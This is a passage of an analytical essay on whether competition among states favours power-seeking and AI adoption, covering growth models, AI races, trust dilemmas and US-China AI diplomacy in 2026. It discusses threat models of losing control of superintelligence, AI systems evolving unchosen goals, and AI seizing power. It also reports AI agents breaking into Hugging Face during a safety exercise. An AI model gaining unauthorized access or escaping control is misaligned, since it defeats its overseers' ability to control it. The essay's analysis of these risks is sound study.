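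A defender of the selection argument can reply that some traits are useful with any technology. The ability to raise taxes and educate people gave states an advantage in the age of steam and would give them one in the age of AI. The reply is good for those traits, since their effects can accumulate through successive technological changes. It is less clearly right for power-seeking, because the rewards for ambition have changed along with technology, sometimes within a single lifetime. Railways and conscription helped Prussia expand, but nationalism later made conquered populations harder to rule, and nuclear weapons made some wars too dangerous to fight.

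Assadi thinks selection could become stronger if technological progress eventually slows or stops, because competition will then have time to favour whichever institutions do best under the conditions that remain. AI could also make institutions more stable. People die and their successors often disagree with them, whereas an AI system need not age, and its owners could restore an earlier copy if its goals began to drift. Assadi suggests that this stability might let humanity choose its future. The same stability could also make inheritance among states more faithful than it has ever been, because a state that had handed much of its administration to AI systems with fixed goals might keep its aims for much longer.

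### Wider gaps and faster copying

The calculations so far have used the growth leads that states had in the past, and AI could make those leads much larger. Assadi describes how a country that automated nearly all its work, including AI research, might grow so quickly that it could conquer the rest. In a milder version, one country's growth accelerates as it did in the industrial revolution, and its share of world output rises from about 15 percent, roughly the present share of China or the United States, to 95 percent. This would take more than 230 years if the country's annual growth rate were 2 percentage points higher than the rest of the world's, and about 16 years if it were 30 points higher. But Assadi also says that several countries might accelerate together, and then their relative positions would change little.

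Which of these happens depends on how quickly others can copy the leader. Let the leader's advantage start at *s* and shrink by a fraction *c* each year as rivals catch up. The yearly advantages then add up to no more than *s*/*c*, however long the process lasts. To go from 10 to 90 percent, the sum has to reach 4.4, so selection can finish only if

*s* > 4.4*c*

If the leading type starts with a growth lead of 2 percentage points, and that lead shrinks by 4 percent a year as others copy it, the type never exceeds about 15 percent of world output. With a lead of 30 points that shrinks at the same rate, it reaches 90 percent in 22 years. If the 30-point lead shrinks by 12 percent a year, the type's share stops at about 57 percent. The 4 percent rate comes from Comin and colleagues, who found that countries converge in their use of a technology at that rate. Growth leads need not shrink at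 the same rate, but the example shows that the outcome depends on how fast a lead shrinks as well as how large it is.

AI could increase both *s* and *c*. Anyone who obtains a model's files can copy them in hours, and engineers can change employers or countries. Horowitz, among others, has suggested that AI developed by commercial firms might therefore spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gaps between them. But data centres, chip factories and power stations take years to build, and Ding and Dafoe think that countries without strong industries will struggle to use what they copy. Their view implies a low *c* for the uses that matter most, even if the models spread quickly.

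Governments may also be slow to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century of ordinary progress during which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, a government that would normally study a rival's success and reform in response might still be studying it when the next technology arrived. Its existing laws and aims would then matter more than usual, because neither learning nor competition would have had time to change them.

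A very fast sweep would also make power-seeking harder to explain by selection. When a useful gene spreads quickly, it carries neighboring genes on the chromosome along with it, an effect biologists call hitchhiking. Similarly, if one state gained a decisive lead because it had the most chips and engineers, its constitution and foreign policy would also become influential. That foreign policy would seem to have been selected for, whether it was expansionist or restrained. With only one or two states in the lead, no observer could separate the traits that caused the lead from those that accompanied it.

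### Centuries and decades

Assadi's view that choice and imitation now outweigh selection draws on work published in 2015 by Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote *Engines of Power*. Dafoe was writing about technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and shapes societies more than they shape it. Most scholars use the term as an insult, because close study of almost any invention shows people arguing over its design and deciding how to use it. Dafoe thinks both sides can be right, because individual choices are visible in the history of one machine or one decade, while broad patterns appear over long periods and many societies.

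He explains the broad patterns with what he calls military–economic adaptationism. Societies can choose among many technologies and ways of organizing themselves, but economic and military competition limits which choices can last. A society that gives up a powerful technology may do well until it faces a rival that has kept it.

In Japan, for example, the Tokugawa rulers controlled gun-making after 1603 and did little to improve guns. For two centuries this did them little harm, because they had no serious enemy at home and oceans protected them from foreign ones. In 1853 American warships arrived with demands that Japan could not refuse, and rapid military reforms followed. A historian looking only at the 1700s would have good reason to say that the Japanese chose their own military technology, but one looking at the whole period from 1600 to 1900 could say that competition eventually forced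 them to change it.

The claim that competition favours powerful states could likewise be true over centuries without being true in any particular decade. It would then be consistent with both the survival of Costa Rica and the disappearance of most of the small states that existed in 1500, but it would be as hard to refute as Schmookler's account of slow selection. A government that has ten years to decide how to use AI also learns little from a tendency that takes three hundred years to appear.

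Calendar years may be the wrong unit, however. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into ten years, a defender of the Darwinian model could argue that a century's worth of selection would also take place in those years. Under the share formula, the change in shares depends on the growth lead multiplied by the number of years it lasts, so a lead of 44 points for ten years changes shares as much as a lead of 2 points for 220 years. Faster technology does not by itself provide such a large lead. For this argument to hold, some states would have to outgrow the others by about eight times as much as China outgrew the rest of the world after 1980, and keep their rivals from copying them for most of the decade.

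## What the objections imply for states equipped with AI

Two recent papers predict that competition will push states towards AI and power. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments will face growing pressure to hand work to AI systems to keep their power relative to other states. A country that still relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind one that hands more of this work to AI. The paper predicts that decision-makers who resist such pressures "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

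Rendall and colleagues predict that the most powerful AI systems will probably belong to states trying to expand their influence, and that states which don't put power first will probably lose influence. They give the second prediction one sentence, with citations to earlier papers on AI, and their case against an AI race does not depend on it.

Using AI and wanting power are different traits. A government may automate its army only because it fears its neighbour, so evidence that competition favours states that use AI is not evidence that it favours states that want power.

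### Few states but many AI systems

AI strengthens the objection that there are too few states for selection to work well. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) suggests that building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental work, would take a rich state with leading laboratories, data centres and chip factories. That points to the United States with its allies, and perhaps China. With only two competitors, luck and the decisions of two governments can determine the outcome. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, but starting such a programme takes far fewer resources than building the AI itself.

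Firms are much more numerous than states and fail more often, so Alchian's reasoning about markets applies well to them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that companies that insist on strict human oversight will be at a disadvantage against companies that let AI make more of their decisions. AI could end up largely running a country's economy, even if the government never sought power, because the firms that kept people in charge had lost their customers.

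AI systems might meet Darwin's conditions better than either states or firms. Assadi imagines "digital minds" that do most of the world's work and make most of its decisions. If people or the systems themselves could easily copy and modify them, the ones that did their jobs best would multiply. They might come to concentrate better, enjoy work more or fear failure more, and they might lose traits that did not help them compete, as whales lost their feet. Their goals could become very different from any that people had chosen.

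Assadi admits that this scenario is highly speculative. But a large population of copied programs would have the accurate inheritance and short generations that states lack. Even good evidence that AI systems evolve would not show that states do. Selection among programs could also weaken the state that runs them, just as competition for office can favour politicians who damage their country.

### Losing influence without dying

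States seldom die now, but AI could make conquest easier, for instance by helping a state find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. But neither prediction requires conquest. A state that kept people rather than AI in its ministries and factories could keep its borders and still lose influence each year. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a country's power may come to depend on how many advanced chips it has, because AI agents running on those chips could do the work of a skilled labour force. In that case, differences in growth would matter more than how often states die.

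Rendall and colleagues note that a decisive lead in superintelligence could instead replace anarchy with hierarchy. This would amount to a single round of selection with one winner. No rival would remain to punish the winner's later mistakes, so the aims it held when it won could last for a very long time. Those aims need not be a conqueror's, since a cautious government might have built the system only because it expected a rival to do so.

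Rulers who drew their revenue and soldiers from AI would also depend less on their citizens, so voters would be less able to restrain them from costly wars.

### Copying the software without the aims

States pass on their traits poorly, partly because nobody can copy the people who run them, as Yudkowsky said of companies. AI removes part of this difficulty. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a human expert needs years of training, whereas anyone with enough computers can duplicate an AI system. A tax office could run ten thousand copies of its best AI inspector or send some to an ally. Katzke and Futerman warn that a rival could also close much of a technological gap cheaply by stealing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves.

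Whether a state that copies another's AI also copies its aims depends on how engineers designed the system. If a conqueror's planning system had intent alignment, meaning that it tried to do what its operator wanted, a peaceful state that copied it would gain the conqueror's skill and keep its own aims. Copying such systems exactly would therefore spread power much more readily than ambition. If engineers had instead trained the system to pursue fixed goals, the new owner would acquire those goals too, unless it could retrain the system.

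Fixed goals could also persist inside one state. Assadi observes that writing, currently our best means of conveying values to later generations, always loses some information. AI systems might preserve very complicated values indefinitely by correcting errors in their data and responding to threats to their hardware. A state that had tied itself to such a system could not give up its aims after a defeat the way West Germany and Japan did, so the objection that governments learn would be much weaker in its case.

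Rulers could use the same method to make restraint permanent, though. Many would not want to make any principle permanent, since a system with a permanent charter might refuse their orders. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would need to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, for the same reason that we might want soldiers to refuse illegal orders.

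### Advice from the same models

Governments can also use AI to learn faster. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that politicians will consult AI systems about which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. A ministry that used to spend years studying a rival's reforms might get a usable plan in a week. Policy changes among states would then come more from learning and less from the decline of states that failed to learn, which would strengthen the critics' case.

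Shared advice could also remove the differences among states that selection depends on. Suppose ten governments must each choose between two policies, one of which will ruin them, and any adviser has a 20 percent chance of recommending the wrong one. If the governments follow ten independent advisers, two on average choose badly, and the other eight show which policy is better. The chance that all ten choose badly is about one in ten million. If they all follow the same AI model, the chance that all ten choose badly is 20 percent. Whether the model is right or wrong, all ten states adopt the same policy, so competition among them cannot select the better one.

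Complete uniformity is unlikely, because the Chinese army will not take its strategy from an American model. The world might divide into two groups of states, each relying on one country's models. Two hundred states might then have only two policies on the questions they put to those models, and one group's success would be little better evidence about its policy than the result of a contest between two states. How uniform policies become depends on how closely governments follow the models' advice and on whether rival companies' models differ much.

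### Bargains that AI could help or spoil

States can change what competition rewards if enough of them act together, as Wendt's argument implies. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI could help monitor arms control and let governments make binding commitments. Assadi examines these possibilities in more detail, starting from two reasons even rational states fail to reach agreements that would benefit both.

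One reason states fight instead of settling is that they have private information. The United States would find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive an attack without revealing something that would help an attacker. The other reason is that states cannot bind themselves to keep an agreement. If two countries agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they might divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting. But the stronger country could then use its new resources to demand more.

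Technology might reduce both problems. Cryptography could allow a state to prove one fact while hiding others, and reliable lie detectors could show how determined a leader was. States could deposit money they would forfeit if they broke a treaty. Rivals might even build machines together to enforce the treaty.

Assadi also describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write software for nuclear inspections that looked honest but cheated. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a state could have used it to claim credit for dismantling weapons it had secretly kept. Rivals who wrote enforcement software together would have to worry about similar tricks. AI might become better at finding these tricks or at hiding them.

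### Three conditions that could stop competitive pressure

Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and names three conditions that might prevent it.

A world government could ban practices that help states compete but that people don't want. It would have to last, since a government that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that life on Earth has left. It could also become a tyranny, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with.

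Strong coordination could achieve the same result without a common ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots for a starting place, then each moved along one place every day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Governments have occasionally managed something similar, as when they restricted the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

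A strong defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary, because a state could ignore its competitors without giving them a chance to overrun it. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands may have been in this position until ships could reach them.

If an evolutionary future is certain when all three are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no *W*) × P(no *C*, given no *W*) × P(no *D*, given no *W* and no *C*)

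Here *W* is a world government, *C* is strong coordination and *D* is a strong defensive advantage. Assadi gives no numbers, but if the three probabilities were, say, 80, 70 and 60 percent, their product would be about 34 percent. Human extinction or a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI could come first, and a 10 percent chance of that would lower the figure to about 30 percent. Somebody who thought each condition had an 80 percent chance of being met, even if the earlier ones failed, would get only 0.8 percent. Assadi argues that a person needs to be very confident in one or more of the conditions to dismiss the danger.

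The product is a lower bound because a condition can be met and still not help; a world government, for example, might choose to ban nothing. But the calculation assumes that competition always decides the outcome when all three conditions are missing, which is close to what the selection argument has to prove. States have lived without a world government and usually without strong coordination, yet many have kept policies that a contest for power should have eliminated. If competition had only a 25 percent chance of deciding the outcome then, the 34 percent would fall to about 8 percent. That chance should be higher over longer periods, since even slow selection would have time to work, and Assadi is considering the whole future.

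### Rivalry that needs no selection

Governments might also race to build AI, or hold back from it, because of what they expect their rivals to do. *Superintelligence Strategy* bases its account of deterrence on such expectations. A state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has reason to fear that the rival may keep control of the system and dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The threatened state is therefore likely to interfere. It might begin by spying, then have hackers covertly sabotage the model's training, then openly attack a data centre's power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centre itself.

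The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If every government knows that an open bid for dominance will provoke sabotage, none should make one, and superintelligence may arrive later. The state that pursues power hardest thus attracts the most resistance, as an expanding state does when its neighbours form a coalition. The paper rejects a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and because no one could verify compliance. It also rejects a single American project to win the race, since satellites would reveal the site and China would not wait for the result.

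Rendall and colleagues are less sure that governments would act. They think cyberattacks might fail to stop a project, and they find it hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. Politicians may also treat superintelligence as science fiction. But if a rival's systems were visibly improving at an explosive rate, Rendall and colleagues think a government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

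Katzke and Futerman argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating on the racers' own assumptions. Those assumptions are that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. A rival would then have good reason to stop the project before it succeeded. If the project's security were weak, the rival could steal the research and keep up. If security were strong, the rival would have more reason to use force. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would also be disastrous, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control it. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system could use it to overthrow democracy at home.

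Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. The invented figures below show how much a state values each outcome in a trust dilemma.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

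If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. Restraint requires more trust when the race is less frightening. If racing alone is worth 9 and racing together 5, restraint is better only when *p* is above five in six. Both cases are trust dilemmas, but governments could easily cooperate in the first and fail to in the second.

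Katzke and Futerman's example shows how distrust can lead a government to take a terrible risk. In it, American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. They build it anyway because they believe that otherwise there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which they consider equally bad. If inspections lowered their estimate for China to 5 percent, the same leaders with the same values would hold back. Their policy would change because they had revised an estimate, without any state having lost influence.

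The argument applies only if superintelligence brings a sudden advantage. If AI strengthened economies gradually, Katzke and Futerman expect that other states could keep up, and states would have less reason to race or attack. They would still compete over growth for decades, and selection would have more time to act than in a short race.

### Diplomacy and calls for a slower pace

The United States and China took a small step towards changing this competition when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate channel for reporting incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one keeps the usual term. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according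 to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. This has already happened within the United States, where nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Chris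 McGuire, a former American official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that current relations between the two countries allow.

In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the AI dialogue between the United States and China now existed and that the two governments were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Such a channel could stop an accident from turning into a war. But the announced terms cover talks and warnings, not inspections or limits on development, so they do little to reduce the reward for being first.

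Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments could go further without a treaty by giving away research on aligning AI. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so a government has reason to help even a competitor copy its safety methods. These methods could spread without giving the state that invented them any advantage.

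Some company leaders wanted to slow development itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match that commitment, and Elon Musk expressed support, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

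Trump rejected a slowdown, and at the end of September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and count his administration among the critics of regulation who warn of losing ground to competitors. Such statements show that leaders fear falling behind, but not that a state would lose influence if it slowed down. It is hard to name a state that has lost influence this way.

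China's conduct also makes it doubtful that anarchy forces states to race. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race nor clear public signs that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the claim that China is racing comes almost entirely from "US-associated actors". The American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China under certain conditions. China could be concealing its plans, but Rendall and his co-authors are more worried that American talk of a race will persuade China to start one.

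### What the selection model can forecast

Selection supports forecasts about many competitors over long periods better than forecasts about two governments over ten years. It supports the following:

- Over a century or more, states that can turn AI into output and revenue will tend to gain influence relative to states that cannot, provided that others are slow to copy them.
- Competition will select more strongly among firms and AI programs than among states. AI could therefore take over much of the work in a country whose government had no wish to compete.
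- Where states copy obedient AI, military and administrative ability will spread further than the ambitions of the states that developed it.
- If many governments rely on the same few models, selection among their policies will weaken.

Several popular forecasts need other evidence:

- Selection does not predict that the United States or China will race, or that either would decline if it slowed down for a year.
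- It does not predict that the winner of a race will be the state that wanted power most. Chips, engineers or luck could matter more.
- It sets no date by which governments must let AI control weapons or write laws.
- It does not imply that agreements to restrain AI will fail, because agreements can change which policies succeed.

Deliberate rivalry can produce many of the same events as selection, including larger AI budgets and weaker regulation. An observer could tell the two apart by looking at when policies change and which states change them.

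| What to observe | If selection is at work | If governments are responding to rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The policy becomes more common as states without it lose influence | Governments adopt the policy when they learn of a rival's plans, before anyone has lost influence |
| Source of the change | States keep their policies, but their shares of influence change | The same governments adopt new policies |
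| A useful practice that rivals have not noticed | States that use it gain influence anyway | Other governments do not react |
| A state with no serious enemy | It loses influence if it does not use AI | It has little reason to use AI for military purposes |
| Proof that a rival is holding back | A state's policy need not change | Governments become more willing to hold back |

Most of what governments did and said in 2026 fits the last column, because they were reacting to rivals' plans before any state had clearly lost influence. To find selection as well, researchers would need to record now how much military, economic and administrative work each state gives to AI, then follow the states' shares of influence for several decades, comparing states with similar wealth and access to chips. The most useful cases would be states that keep people in charge even though their governments know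 they may lose influence by doing so.
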